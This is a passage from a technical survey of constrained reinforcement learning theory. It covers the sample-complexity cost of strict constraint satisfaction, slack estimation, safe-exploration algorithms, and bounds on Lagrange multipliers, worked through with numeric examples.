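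Lowering the threshold also creates slack of order ε, so the algorithm can cap the multiplier at order 1/(ε(1−γ)) without knowing ζ. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the cap is 640. Such a large cap does not require more samples, even though the multiplier magnifies errors in the estimated constraint value. The multiplier determines which policy the algorithm picks, but the proof then bounds the errors in that policy's reward value and constraint value separately, rather than the error in the combined signal r + λc, and neither bound has λ as a factor.

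The algorithm chooses its policies using the same samples that determine the model's errors, so it might favor policies whose value the model overestimates by chance. Guarding against this for every possible policy would take S times as many samples. Vaswani and colleagues round the multiplier to a finite grid, and each grid point yields one policy, so they only have to guard against it for a limited set. They also add tiny random amounts to the rewards. With high probability, this gives every state a clear best action at every grid point, so small changes in the model don't change the policy. The cap then affects the sample count only through a logarithm.

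### What zero violation costs in reward

For strict feasibility, the algorithm instead raises the threshold to b + Δ, where Δ covers the estimation and optimization errors. π* may then violate the constraint in the model. If its constraint value is underestimated by Δ, π* reaches only b − Δ, which is 2Δ below the raised threshold. The exchange-rate inequality bounds the resulting loss in reward by 2Δλ*, where λ* is an optimal multiplier for the tightened model.

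Since λ* can be of order 1/((1−γ)ζ), keeping the loss below ε requires Δ to be of order ε(1−γ)ζ. The estimation error α must be at least as small, and substituting ε(1−γ)ζ for α in 1/((1−γ)³α²) gives the strict count. For γ = 0.9, ζ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm must estimate constraint values to within about 0.001, but reward values only to within about 0.1.

The two-action example, where the best policy mixes the actions equally and earns H/2, shows that this loss can really occur. Suppose the model is correct except that it puts action 2's constraint value at b + ζ − ε' instead of b + ζ. To meet the threshold in the model, the policy must take action 2 with probability

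ζ/(2ζ − ε') ≈ 1/2 + ε'/(4ζ).

It therefore earns about Hε'/(4ζ) less than the optimum. To keep this loss below ε, the error ε' must be at most about 4εζ/H, which is again of order ε(1−γ)ζ when H = 1/(1−γ).

The policy takes action 2 about half the time, so the model underestimates the policy's constraint value by about ε'/2. The true constraint value therefore exceeds the threshold by about ε'/2. Each unit of this unnecessary surplus reduces the reward by the multiplier, λ* = H/(2ζ), so the loss is about λ*ε'/2.

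The next table gives the exact loss for H = 10 and an error of ε' = 0.01. The last column uses the modified version of the example, where λ* is 2 for every value of the slack.

| Slack ζ | Probability of action 2 | Reward lost when action 2 earns 0 | Reward lost when action 2 earns 10 − 4ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.26 | 0.011 |
| 0.02 | 0.667 | 1.67 | 0.013 |

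An error in the other direction leads to a violation. If ζ = 0.1 and the model overstates action 2's constraint value by 0.01, the policy takes action 2 with probability 0.476 and misses the threshold by about 0.005. Relaxed feasibility with ε = 0.1 allows this shortfall, but strict feasibility does not. Because the algorithm can't determine the direction of its error, it must leave a margin to ensure strict feasibility. When that margin isn't needed, the policy exceeds the threshold and gives up reward unnecessarily.

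As the last column shows, small slack makes the loss from the error large only when λ* is large. The warehouse robot has λ* = 4/3, so it loses only about 0.013 parcels from an unnecessary surplus of 0.01 collisions. An algorithm given only H = 100 and ζ = 1 has to allow for a loss of one parcel. Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm sets its number of samples in advance from ζ, so it collects just as much data when λ* turns out to be small.

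### A family of problems that forces the dependence

Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can remove the factor of 1/ζ² in general. Their proof uses a family of CMDPs in which a tiny difference in one transition probability changes the best policy.

In each CMDP, a binary tree of deterministic moves leads from the starting state to S + 1 gates. At a gate, the agent turns left or right:

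- Turning right earns no reward and gives a constraint value of b + ζ, like action 2 in the example.
- Turning left leads to a work state that pays one unit of reward per step until the agent drops out. The total reward is of order 1/(1−γ), but the constraint value is slightly below b, with a shortfall x of order ζ.

In the work state, the agent chooses among A actions that differ only in the probability of staying there for another step. Gate 0 has only one action, whose staying probability is slightly higher than the ordinary one. In the base CMDP, all actions at the other gates have the ordinary probability, so the best policy goes to gate 0. The family also contains SA variants. In each, one action at one other gate has a staying probability slightly higher than gate 0's, so the best policy goes to that gate.

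A longer stay raises both values by an amount of order ε' = ε(1−γ)ζ. When the slack is small, this is far too little reward to matter by itself. But it also reduces the shortfall from turning left, so the agent can turn left more often and still satisfy the constraint. If the shortfall falls from x to x − ε', the allowed probability of turning left rises from ζ/(ζ + x) to ζ/(ζ + x − ε'), an increase of order ε'/ζ. Each left turn earns about 1/(1−γ), so the gain in reward is of order ε'/((1−γ)ζ) = ε. An algorithm that misses the special action therefore does not come within ε of the optimum.

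The rest of the proof treats the algorithm as a statistical test. Suppose it succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ on every CMDP in the family. On the base CMDP, it must then usually return a policy that goes to gate 0 and turns left there nearly as often as the constraint allows. On any variant, it may return such a policy only with probability below δ. Now suppose that, on the base CMDP, the algorithm takes too few samples from some state-action pair. Typical data from the base CMDP would then be at least 4δ times as likely under the variant in which that pair is special as under the base CMDP. The algorithm would therefore return such a policy on that variant with probability at least 3δ, which contradicts the assumption.

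The required number of samples follows from how little each one reveals. The agent leaves a work state with a probability of order 1−γ per step, and the special action changes this probability by an amount of order (1−γ)²ε'. Detecting such a change takes about

(1−γ)/((1−γ)²ε')² = 1/((1−γ)³ε'²)

samples. Any of the SA pairs could be the special one, so the algorithm has to sample all of them this often. Substituting ε' = ε(1−γ)ζ gives SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²), the same order as the upper bound. The theorem requires γ to be close enough to 1 that the walk through the tree causes little discounting, and ε and δ to be small.

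All members of the family share the same slack ζ and the same safest policies, which turn right at a gate. Giving the algorithm the slack and a safe policy would therefore not reduce the number of samples required. Estimating an unknown ζ is a separate task that usually takes fewer samples.

The construction does not apply to relaxed feasibility. In any variant, the agent can ignore the special action, go to gate 0 and turn left as often as the variant's best policy does. This loses very little reward and violates the constraint by order ε', which is within the tolerance.

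### Average reward, online learning and several constraints

Later papers find the same separation in other settings. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, simulator | SA·L/ε² samples | SA·L/(ε²ζ²) samples |
| Episodes of H steps, no simulator | SAH³/ε² episodes | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes |
| Discounted, simulator, d constraints | d·SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples | d³·SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples |

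The average-reward results come from *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025). Values and the slack lie between 0 and 1. L is the sum of two bounds. The first is on how much the starting state can affect the total reward or constraint value in the long run, beyond any difference in the averages. The second is on the expected number of steps before the agent settles into states that it will keep revisiting.

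Wei and colleagues approximate the average-reward problem by a discounted one, and strict feasibility requires a closer approximation. They set the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) to 16L/ε for relaxed feasibility and 128L/(εζ) for strict feasibility. With L = 10 and ε = ζ = 0.1, the horizon rises from 1,600 steps to 128,000. Their upper bounds also assume a limit on the variance of every policy's discounted values.

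Their lower bound for strict feasibility has two parts. One depends on the starting state's influence and holds for all algorithms, including those that choose each query based on earlier results. The other depends on the settling time and holds only for algorithms that sample every state-action pair equally often. Both parts contain the factor 1/ζ², so adaptive sampling might reduce the dependence on the settling time but can't remove the dependence on slack.

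Without a simulator, the agent can learn about a state only by reaching it. Liu and colleagues show that this does not change the order of the number of samples needed. Their strict bound is SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes of H transitions each. Because the transition probabilities may differ from step to step, the model has SAH combinations of state, action and step, so the bound amounts to H⁵/(ε²ζ²) transitions per combination. This is Vaswani and colleagues' count per state-action pair with H in place of 1/(1−γ). Liu and colleagues compare their strict bound with that simulator lower bound and do not prove a new one for episodic problems.

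Their agent explores by adding a bonus to uncertain rewards and subtracting one from uncertain costs. This makes the constraint look easier to satisfy than it is, so for strict feasibility they tighten the threshold. For relaxed feasibility they loosen it, which they say is needed to keep ζ out of the bound. For the warehouse robot, with H = 100 and ζ = 1, the strict bound is H²/ζ² = 10,000 times the relaxed one. Under either goal, the robot may exceed its collision limit while learning.

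Buckley and colleagues prove the bounds for d constraints. The bounds include one factor of d because the grid of multipliers has d dimensions, so the logarithm of its size is proportional to d. Requiring strict feasibility adds another factor of d² to their bound, but this may not be necessary. Raising every threshold by 2Δ lowers the optimal value by at most 2Δ times the sum of the optimal multipliers, and that sum is at most 1/((1−γ)ζ) for any number of constraints.

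### When violation must grow more slowly than √T

A similar limit applies to violations during learning. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* that if an algorithm's violation over T episodes grows more slowly than √T, its regret is at least of order √T/ζ on some problems.

The proof compares two problems with a single state and two actions. Both have a threshold of 1/2, and the constraint signal is a coin toss that gives 0 or 1. The problems differ only in the average constraint value of action 1:

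| | Reward | Constraint value in problem A | Constraint value in problem B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 − e | 1/2 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1/2 + ζ | 1/2 + ζ |

Here e is about 0.35/√T. Suppose an algorithm takes action 2 in a fraction f of the episodes. In problem A, its total shortfall is

T((1 − f)e − fζ).

Since Te is of order √T, the shortfall can grow more slowly than √T only if f is at least about e/(e + ζ). But T coin tosses are too few to reliably tell an average of 1/2 from an average of 1/2 − e, so with constant probability the algorithm takes action 2 about as often in problem B. Action 1 is safe in that problem, and each use of action 2 loses half a unit of reward. The regret is therefore at least about Te/(2(e + ζ)), which is of order √T/ζ as long as ζ is larger than e.

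For example, let T be 1,000,000, so √T is 1,000. To avoid any violation in problem A, the algorithm must take action 2 in 0.35% of episodes when ζ = 0.1 and in 3.4% when ζ = 0.01. If it does the same in problem B, its regret is about 1,760 when ζ = 0.1 and 17,100 when ζ = 0.01. Regret is higher for the smaller ζ because a less safe alternative has to be used more often to offset the same shortfall, and each use gives up the same amount of reward.

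The argument fails when violation of order √T is acceptable, because an algorithm can then always take action 1 without distinguishing problem A from problem B. Action 1 is optimal in problem B, and in problem A it leads to a total violation of Te, or about 350 in the example.

Stradi and colleagues also give an algorithm that uses this freedom in general tabular CMDPs. Its regret and hard violation are both of order √T, with no factor of 1/ζ. It requires a feasible policy to exist, but not a strictly feasible one. In each episode, it chooses among all policies that might satisfy the constraint given the data so far. This set contains π* with high probability, so the constraint adds nothing to the regret, and the violations come only from estimation errors, which add up to order √T. Tabular problems therefore don't require the 1/ζ factors found in the √T violation bounds of many primal-dual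 methods.

The lower bound applies to any algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly than √T, including one whose total violation stays constant or one that is safe in every episode. The calculation lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones, so the bound covers cumulative violation as well as hard violation. It also agrees with the simulator result. A regret of √T/ζ over T episodes gives an average loss of 1/(ζ√T), which falls to ε after 1/(ε²ζ²) episodes.

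For slack below 1, Stradi and colleagues' own algorithms for safety in every episode and for constant violation have regret bounds that grow faster, like √T/ζ². For safety in every episode, ζ is the margin of the safe policy given to the algorithm. Their results do not show whether the extra factor of 1/ζ is necessary.

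## Estimating an unknown slack from data

Ding and colleagues (2023) call Slater's condition mild because one usually knows a strictly feasible policy. Germano, Stradi and colleagues (2024), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints*, call it "extremely unreasonable in practice" to assume that an algorithm knows the slack ζ. The two statements are compatible because a learner can know a strictly feasible policy without knowing ζ.

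Sometimes a safe policy's margin is known in advance. If the warehouse robot is allowed to stay parked, doing so causes no collisions, so that policy's margin under a limit of two is exactly 2, the largest possible. Stradi and colleagues cite such "do-nothing" policies to defend the assumption that the learner knows a safe policy and its costs. But this only works for limits on harm. A robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions can't comply by doing nothing, and the margin of an active policy depends on the environment.

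The objection is strongest in the setting that Germano and colleagues study, where constraints may change arbitrarily from episode to episode. The slack ζ is then the largest margin by which a single policy can satisfy the constraints in every episode, including future ones, so nobody could measure it in advance. If the constraint signals instead come from one fixed distribution, a learner can estimate ζ from data.

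### Why the estimate should err low

Underestimating the slack ζ leads to extra computation, while a large overestimate can cause a permanent constraint violation. A lower bound on ζ is therefore safer, and it is also easier to obtain. No policy has a margin above ζ, so the measured margin of any single policy, minus an allowance for sampling error, is a lower bound. An upper bound has to cover every policy, including those the agent has never tried.

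Suppose the operator wants to show with 95% confidence that the robot's long route, whose true margin is 1, has a margin of at least about 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expectation. Here it calls for

R²·ln(20)/(2·0.5²)

episodes, where R is the largest possible number of collisions in one episode. If the robot could collide at all 100 steps, this is about 60,000 episodes. If it stops for inspection after its fifth collision, 150 episodes are enough.

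Buckley and colleagues point out that their algorithm works with any positive lower bound on the slack, although a bound of half the true slack quadruples the number of samples needed for strict feasibility.

### Maximizing the constraint value in a simulator

With one constraint, the agent only needs to find the largest V_c, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with c as the reward. The difficulty is deciding how many samples to take, because the required accuracy depends on the unknown ζ. Vaswani and colleagues solve this by repeatedly halving a guess g, starting from the largest possible value, 1/(1−γ):

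1. Draw enough samples from the simulator to estimate the largest V_c to within g. This takes about 1/((1−γ)³g²) samples per state-action pair.
2. Compute the estimated slack, which is the estimate of the largest V_c minus b.
3. If the estimated slack is at least 9g in absolute value, stop and return it. Otherwise, halve g and start again.

When the method stops, the error is at most g, which is at most a ninth of the estimate. The estimate is therefore within an eighth of the true slack ζ, although the paper's main text states only a factor of two. Multiplying the estimate by 8/9 gives a value between 0.8ζ and ζ. This correction is unnecessary for a cap set at twice the slack bound, which already allows for an overestimate of an eighth.

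The method needs on the order of SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) samples in total for S states and A actions. For γ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.1, this formula gives 100,000 samples per state-action pair, but it omits a large constant factor. The guess g starts at 10, and the method stops after halving it ten times, when g is about 0.0098. Since g is then about a tenth of the slack, the last round alone takes about 100 times as many samples as the formula gives. The earlier rounds together add a third as many as the last, which brings the total to about 14 million per pair, before other constants and logarithms. By the same calculation, finding a strictly feasible policy with ε = 0.1 takes about a billion samples per pair, so estimating the slack adds relatively few.

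If no policy can meet the constraint, the estimated slack becomes clearly negative and the method also stops. If the slack is exactly zero, the method keeps halving forever. A user who interrupts it learns that the slack is below 10g, but no finite number of samples can show that the slack is zero.

With several constraints, maximizing each constraint value separately can overstate the slack. Suppose route A beats the collision limit by 2 and misses an energy limit by 1, while route B does the reverse. Taken separately, each limit has a slack of 2, but the best compromise, an even mix of the routes, beats each limit by only 0.5. To find the slack, the agent must therefore maximize the smallest margin. Buckley and colleagues say that the slack is hard to estimate in practice and leave the question of how much effort this takes to future work.

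### Searching without a simulator

Without a simulator, the agent has to look for a safe policy by acting. CV-OPS, an algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, assumes only that a strictly feasible policy exists. It begins with a search phase that ignores the reward and uses two learners. The first chooses policies, and the second chooses a weight for each constraint, with the weights summing to one. Each episode of the search has four steps:

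1. The first learner picks a policy and the second picks the weights.
2. The agent runs the policy and records its shortfall or surplus in every constraint.
3. The first learner updates its policy to reduce the weighted shortfall. The second moves weight towards the constraints with the largest shortfalls.
4. The agent adds up the surpluses in each constraint since the start. If the smallest of these totals exceeds a threshold, the search ends.

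The threshold after t episodes is twice the sum of the two learners' regret bounds plus an allowance for chance, and it grows like √(t log t). The safest policy has a surplus of at least ζ under any weights, so the first learner's average surplus approaches at least ζ. The second learner ensures that the smallest average surplus across the constraints is nearly as large as the weighted average. The smallest total surplus therefore grows roughly like ζt and eventually exceeds the threshold.

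The estimated slack is the smallest total divided by t, minus an allowance for chance. With high probability, it lies between ζ/2 and ζ. The lower bound follows from the stopping rule. Let e be the combined error per episode from regret and chance. The estimate is at least ζ − e, and the search continues until it is also at least e. Since ζ − e and e sum to ζ, one of them is at least ζ/2, and so the estimate is too.

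The search also yields a safe policy, the mixture of all the policies tried, whose margin is at least the estimated slack. Stradi and colleagues pass this policy and the estimated slack to another algorithm, S-OPS, which learns to earn reward safely. A primal-dual method could instead use the estimate to set its cap, which would be at most twice as high as the cap computed from ζ.

### How long the search takes

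Stradi and colleagues bound the length of the search by a constant divided by ζ⁴. The bound does not depend on the total number of episodes, but it is 10,000 times larger if the slack is ten times smaller. The fourth power comes from a simplification in the proof, which replaces √(t ln t) with the larger t^(3/4). Keeping the logarithm gives a bound of 1/ζ², up to logarithmic factors, which grows a little more than 100-fold for the same change in slack.

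Even this can be very long. The allowance for chance in the stopping threshold is 8H√(2t ln(1/δ)), where δ is the permitted probability of error. For episodes of 100 steps and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,960√t. The two-route robot's average surplus can't stay above its slack, so its total surplus doesn't reach the threshold until √t is about 1,960/ζ. The table shows the effect of lowering the collision limit.

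| Collision limit | Slack ζ | Published bound, relative to first row | Earliest end of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.8 million episodes |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 380 million episodes |
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 100 million | 38 billion episodes |
| 1 | 0 | None | Never |

At one episode per minute, the search in the first row would take more than seven years. Most of this time comes from allowing for up to 100 collisions per episode, as in the 60,000-episode calculation above.

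When the slack is zero, the search never ends and the agent never starts learning about reward. With a limit of one collision, this doesn't hurt the two-route robot, because the long route is the only safe choice. But if another route also caused one collision and delivered more parcels, the agent would have no reason to prefer it, and regret could grow linearly with the number of episodes. The same can happen with positive slack if the run ends before the search does.

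The agent may violate the constraints during the search. The published bound on hard violation counts the largest possible violation in every search episode, so it is also of order 1/ζ⁴. With one constraint, the violation is much smaller, because a policy's shortfall is never more than the distance between its margin and ζ, and these distances sum to the first learner's regret. Hard violation during the search is therefore of order √(t log t), or 1/ζ up to logarithmic factors. This argument fails with several constraints, because a policy that does well under the current weights may badly violate a constraint with little weight.

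### Staying safe from the first episode

No search can guarantee safety from the start without prior knowledge. Suppose the robot doesn't know which of its two routes is dangerous. Any policy takes one of the routes with probability at least 1/2. If that route is the dangerous one, the expected number of collisions is at least 2.5, above the limit of two. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Martino Bernasconi and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can achieve both sublinear regret and safety in every episode, even when the agent makes a single choice per episode.

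A known safe policy with known expected costs removes this obstacle. Tao Liu and colleagues used one in 2021 to keep every episode safe in tabular problems with unknown transitions. Archana Bura and colleagues reduced the regret bound's dependence on the number of states in 2022. According to Zuo and Stradi, the main regret term in both results is proportional to √T/m over T episodes, where m is the known policy's margin.

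S-OPS shows how the margin pays for exploration. At the start of each episode, the algorithm tosses a weighted coin to choose between the known policy and a new one, then follows the chosen policy to the end. Let x be a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's shortfall. The algorithm runs the known policy with probability

p = x/(x + m),

which makes the expected surplus from the known policy, pm, equal to the expected shortfall from the new one, (1−p)x. If x is zero or negative, it always runs the new policy.

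Suppose the new policy is the robot's short route, which actually causes four collisions. In the first episode, the algorithm must assume that it causes 100. The next table shows how often the algorithm runs the new policy as this estimate improves. The known policy is either the long route or a policy that takes the short route with probability 0.3 and has a margin of 0.1.

| Pessimistic estimate of collisions | New policy runs when m = 1 | New policy runs when m = 0.1 |
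|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 episode in 99 | 1 episode in 981 |
| 6 | 1 episode in 5 | 1 episode in 41 |
| 4 | 1 episode in 3 | 1 episode in 21 |

In the last row, both known policies lead to the optimal mix of 1/3 short and 2/3 long routes, since the policy with m = 0.1 already includes some short routes. A small margin slows learning but doesn't change the final mix.

Overstating the margin is dangerous here too. If the algorithm uses m = 1 when the true value is 0.1, it tries the new policy once in 99 episodes instead of once in 981. If that policy collided at every step, the expected number of collisions would be 2.89, violating the constraint by almost the full 0.9 by which the margin was overstated.

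The guarantee applies to the expected number of collisions, averaged over the coin toss. The robot may still collide many times in an episode where the new policy runs. The rule is therefore better suited to limiting minor damage than to preventing rare disasters.

### When the known margin is smaller than the slack

Zuo and Stradi ask whether an agent can start from a known policy with a small margin m, find one with a margin close to ζ, and stay safe throughout. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, keeps two estimates. The optimistic estimate is the largest margin any policy could have, given the data so far. A linear program computes it together with a policy that might achieve it. The pessimistic estimate is the smallest margin that this policy could have. With high probability, ζ lies between the two estimates.

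The agent explores by mixing the candidate policy with the known one, using the same coin-toss rule, until either m or the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one. It then has a policy with a known margin of at least ζ/2, which it passes to S-OPS.

The gap between the two estimates limits how long the search lasts. Over n exploratory episodes, the gaps add up to order √n, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem. Each gap is larger than ζ/2, since otherwise the search would have ended, so n is at most of order 1/ζ² and the gaps add up to at most order 1/ζ. Before each exploratory episode, the agent runs the known policy x/m times on average, and x is never larger than the gap. The whole search therefore takes about 1/(mζ) episodes.

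The table compares regret bounds for algorithms that start from a known safe policy and stay safe in every episode. It assumes margins below 1 and omits all other factors. Tao Liu and colleagues developed OptPess-LP, and Kihyun Yu and colleagues refined Bura and colleagues' method into DOPE+ in 2025.

| Algorithm | Rewards | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | Fixed distribution | √T/m + 1/m² |
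| DOPE+ | Fixed distribution | √T/m + 1/m² |
| S-OPS, original analysis | Change arbitrarily | √T/m² |
| S-OPS, Zuo and Stradi's analysis | Change arbitrarily | √T/m |
| MA-OPS | Change arbitrarily | √T/ζ + 1/(mζ) |

The better bound for S-OPS comes from the coin-toss rule, which implies that p is at most (1−p)x/m. The proof therefore only needs to sum the estimated shortfalls x weighted by 1−p, the probability that the new policy runs. The original proof summed them without these weights, which added another factor of 1/m to the bound.

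In the MA-OPS bound, the initial margin affects only the term for the search, which doesn't grow with T. With m = 0.1, ζ = 1 and a million episodes, the last two rows of the table give 10,000 for S-OPS and 1,010 for MA-OPS. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can avoid either term in the MA-OPS bound.

The omitted factors matter a lot in practice because the search term grows with the cube of the number of states. These algorithms count a location at two different steps as two states, so a robot with ten locations and 100 steps has 1,000 states. With two actions, the full MA-OPS bound falls below the S-OPS bound only after about 2.4 trillion episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

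There may be an easier way to raise m. As Zuo and Stradi note, the known margin may be small only because the information about costs is cautious. If the operator knows only that the long route causes at most 1.9 collisions on average, m is 0.1, although the true margin is 1. The operator can safely run the long route by itself, and if no episode can have more than five collisions, 150 such episodes would typically raise m to about 0.5. MA-OPS doesn't do this, because it discards the data from episodes in which it runs the known policy.

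## Algorithms whose multiplier stays bounded without knowing the slack

An algorithm cannot estimate the slack ζ from data when the constraint signals can change arbitrarily between episodes. Several recent algorithms for this setting do not take ζ as an input either. Their multiplier λ provably stays below a level that depends on ζ, provided some policy has a margin of at least ζ in every episode. The drift argument bounded λ for particular policy updates, whereas the newer proofs apply to any policy-learning algorithm with a certain kind of regret guarantee.

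### Regret over a whole run and over every stretch

These proofs treat a primal-dual method as a game. In episode t, a policy player picks π_t and a multiplier player picks λ_t. The first tries to maximize the Lagrangian, and the second tries to minimize it:

L_t(π, λ) = V_{r,t}(π) + λ(V_{c,t}(π) − b).

The subscript t marks values under that episode's reward and constraint signals. Over a stretch I of consecutive episodes, the players' regrets against a fixed policy π and a fixed multiplier λ are

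policy regret = Σ_{t∈I} (L_t(π, λ_t) − L_t(π_t, λ_t)),

multiplier regret = Σ_{t∈I} (L_t(π_t, λ_t) − L_t(π_t, λ)).

A player has no regret in the ordinary sense if its regret against any fixed alternative over all T episodes grows more slowly than T. It has no interval regret if its regret on every interval of consecutive episodes is at most of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

The difference matters because regret can be negative. A player who switches at the right moments can beat every fixed choice, and ordinary regret lets a lead built up early offset a later loss. The idea of requiring more than low ordinary regret comes from *Online Learning under Budget and ROI Constraints via Weak Adaptivity* (2023), by Matteo Castiglioni, Andrea Celli and Christian Kroer, which studies bidders with one budget constraint and one return-on-investment constraint.

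### Zero regret with a large violation

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2024), in *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization*, construct a problem in which neither player has any regret overall, yet the violation grows in proportion to T. The learner makes one decision per round, choosing among three actions. Here is their example with ζ = 0.1 and T = 30,000:

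| | Rounds 1–10,000 | Rounds 10,001–20,000 | Rounds 20,001–30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of action 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of action 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward of action 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin of action 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Margin of actions 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

The policy player picks action 3 in the first phase and action 2 in the other two. The multiplier player keeps λ at 0 for the first two phases and then raises it to its cap of 1/ζ = 10. In the last phase, action 2 therefore scores −1 per round, while action 1 would score +1.

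| Phase | Policy player's score | Score of always picking action 1 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 0 | −10,000 |
| Second | 10,000 | 0 | −10,000 |
| Third | −10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

Always picking action 2 or action 3 would score 0 in total, so no fixed action beats the policy player. The multiplier player has no regret either. Its choice makes no difference while the margin is zero, and the highest allowed multiplier is best when the policy falls short. But the policy falls short by 0.1 in each of the last 10,000 rounds, for a cumulative violation of 1,000, or ζT/3. (The paper's description of the example gives a shortfall of 1 in the last phase, but its proof uses ζ. With the cap at 1/ζ, any larger shortfall would make the policy player's regret positive.)

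A higher cap doesn't solve the problem. In this example, doubling it to 20 gives the policy player positive regret, but shortening the last phase to T/5 brings the regret back to zero and leaves a violation of T/50.

The players in the example are artificial, since they switch exactly when the phases change. The example shows that ordinary no-regret guarantees are not enough to prove a small violation, but not that common algorithms fail. An interval guarantee excludes this behavior, because the regret of 20,000 in the last phase is far above √T, about 173.

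An earlier remedy, used by Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2022) in *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints*, was to switch to minimizing the violation at some point in the run. Bernasconi and colleagues point out that choosing when to switch requires knowing the slack.

### Why interval guarantees keep the multiplier bounded

The argument is easiest to follow with one constraint and the usual update λ_{t+1} = max(0, λ_t − η(V_{c,t}(π_t) − b)). Suppose that λ reaches some high level Λ. Consider its final climb from 2H/ζ to Λ, and let n be the number of episodes this takes. Ignoring the size of a single step at either end, the proof by Germano and colleagues runs as follows:

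1. **The climb is slow.** One update raises λ by at most ηH, so n is at least (Λ − 2H/ζ)/(ηH).
2. **The policy player scores well.** The safe policy π̄ would score at least λ_tζ, which is at least 2H, in every episode of the climb. If the policy player's regret on this stretch is at most R_P, its total score is at least 2Hn − R_P.
3. **The multiplier player limits that score.** With λ fixed at zero, the total score would be just the reward, which is at most Hn. If the multiplier player's regret on this stretch is at most R_M, the actual total is at most Hn + R_M.
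4. **The climb must therefore be short.** Steps 2 and 3 give Hn ≤ R_P + R_M. Combining this with step 1 gives Λ ≤ 2H/ζ + η(R_P + R_M).

Steps 2 and 3 need interval guarantees because the climb may be only a small part of the run. With ordinary guarantees, either player could have large regret during the climb and offset it with gains from earlier episodes.

The standard analysis of gradient descent bounds the multiplier player's regret R_M by the squared starting distance divided by 2η, plus a term that is negligible when η is small. The climb starts at distance 2H/ζ from zero, so ηR_M is at most about 2H²/ζ². The policy player's regret R_P is of order √T times the range of the scores, and this range grows with Λ. If η is a small enough multiple of 1/√T, ηR_P is only a small fraction of Λ. Λ is therefore at most of order H²/ζ². The designer can choose η from T and the size of the problem,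 without knowing ζ.

This bound is looser than the crude bound H/ζ on an optimal multiplier. Step 3 leaves out the penalties that the policy player incurs while λ is rising. Bernasconi and colleagues include them and bound the sum of the multipliers by 13d/ζ, for d constraints and rewards of at most 1 per round. They call this the self-bounding property.

### When constraints conflict

With several constraints, large multipliers don't immediately make the policy safe. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (Chiefari, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two constraints whose multipliers are both 2/ζ. If ζ = 0.1, both multipliers are 20. The safe action beats each limit by 0.1 and earns at most 1, so its score is at most 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Another action also earns 1, but misses the first limit by 0.2 and beats the second by 1. Its score is 1 − 4 + 20 = 17, so the learner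 chooses it over the safe action and keeps violating the first constraint.

This preference doesn't last, because the surplus quickly lowers the second multiplier. If these two actions are the only ones available and both earn a reward of 1, the learner switches to the safe action once the second multiplier falls to a third of the first. By then, the first has risen only from 20 to 22.5, while the second has fallen from 20 to 7.5.

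Chiefari and colleagues prove that the sum of the multipliers stays below 14d/ζ even when rewards and constraints change arbitrarily. In their setting, the learner sees each round's rewards and costs before acting, so it can choose the action with the best score. Only the multiplier player needs a regret guarantee over intervals, which gradient descent provides. They warn that the common alternative, a multiplicative update based on entropy, may guarantee low regret only over the whole run.

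### From single decisions to constrained decision processes

For a tabular CMDP with unknown transitions, the policy player also needs an interval guarantee. Germano and colleagues provided the first such algorithm, assuming full feedback, which means that after each episode the agent sees the reward and constraint signals for every state and action, including those it didn't visit. The policy player takes a gradient step on the occupancy measure, then projects the result onto the set of occupancy measures consistent with some plausible transition model. The squared distance between two occupancy measures is always bounded, so the regret analysis can start at any episode. But the projection requires solving a convex program in every episode.

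Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback*, removed the need for full feedback and for the convex program. Under bandit feedback, the agent sees only the signals along the path it took. To correct for this, the algorithm divides each observed loss by an upper estimate of the probability of visiting that state and taking that action. It adds an exploration bonus and updates the action probabilities with an exponential factor, one state at a time.

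As in the drift argument, exponential updates require mixing with a uniform distribution, here with weight 1/T after every update. This technique, known as fixed share, gives the first interval guarantee for Markov decision processes with changing losses and bandit feedback.

In both algorithms, the policy player divides its step size by the largest range of scores so far, since a larger λ makes the scores larger. The bounds on the sum of the multipliers are

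20dH²/ζ² with full feedback,

112dH²/ζ² with bandit feedback.

These bounds hold with high probability if they are at most T^(1/4), the cap that both algorithms place on each multiplier. The cap depends only on the length of the run, and it gives the algorithms a guarantee even when the slack is tiny or zero.

### The smaller of √T/ζ² and T^(3/4)

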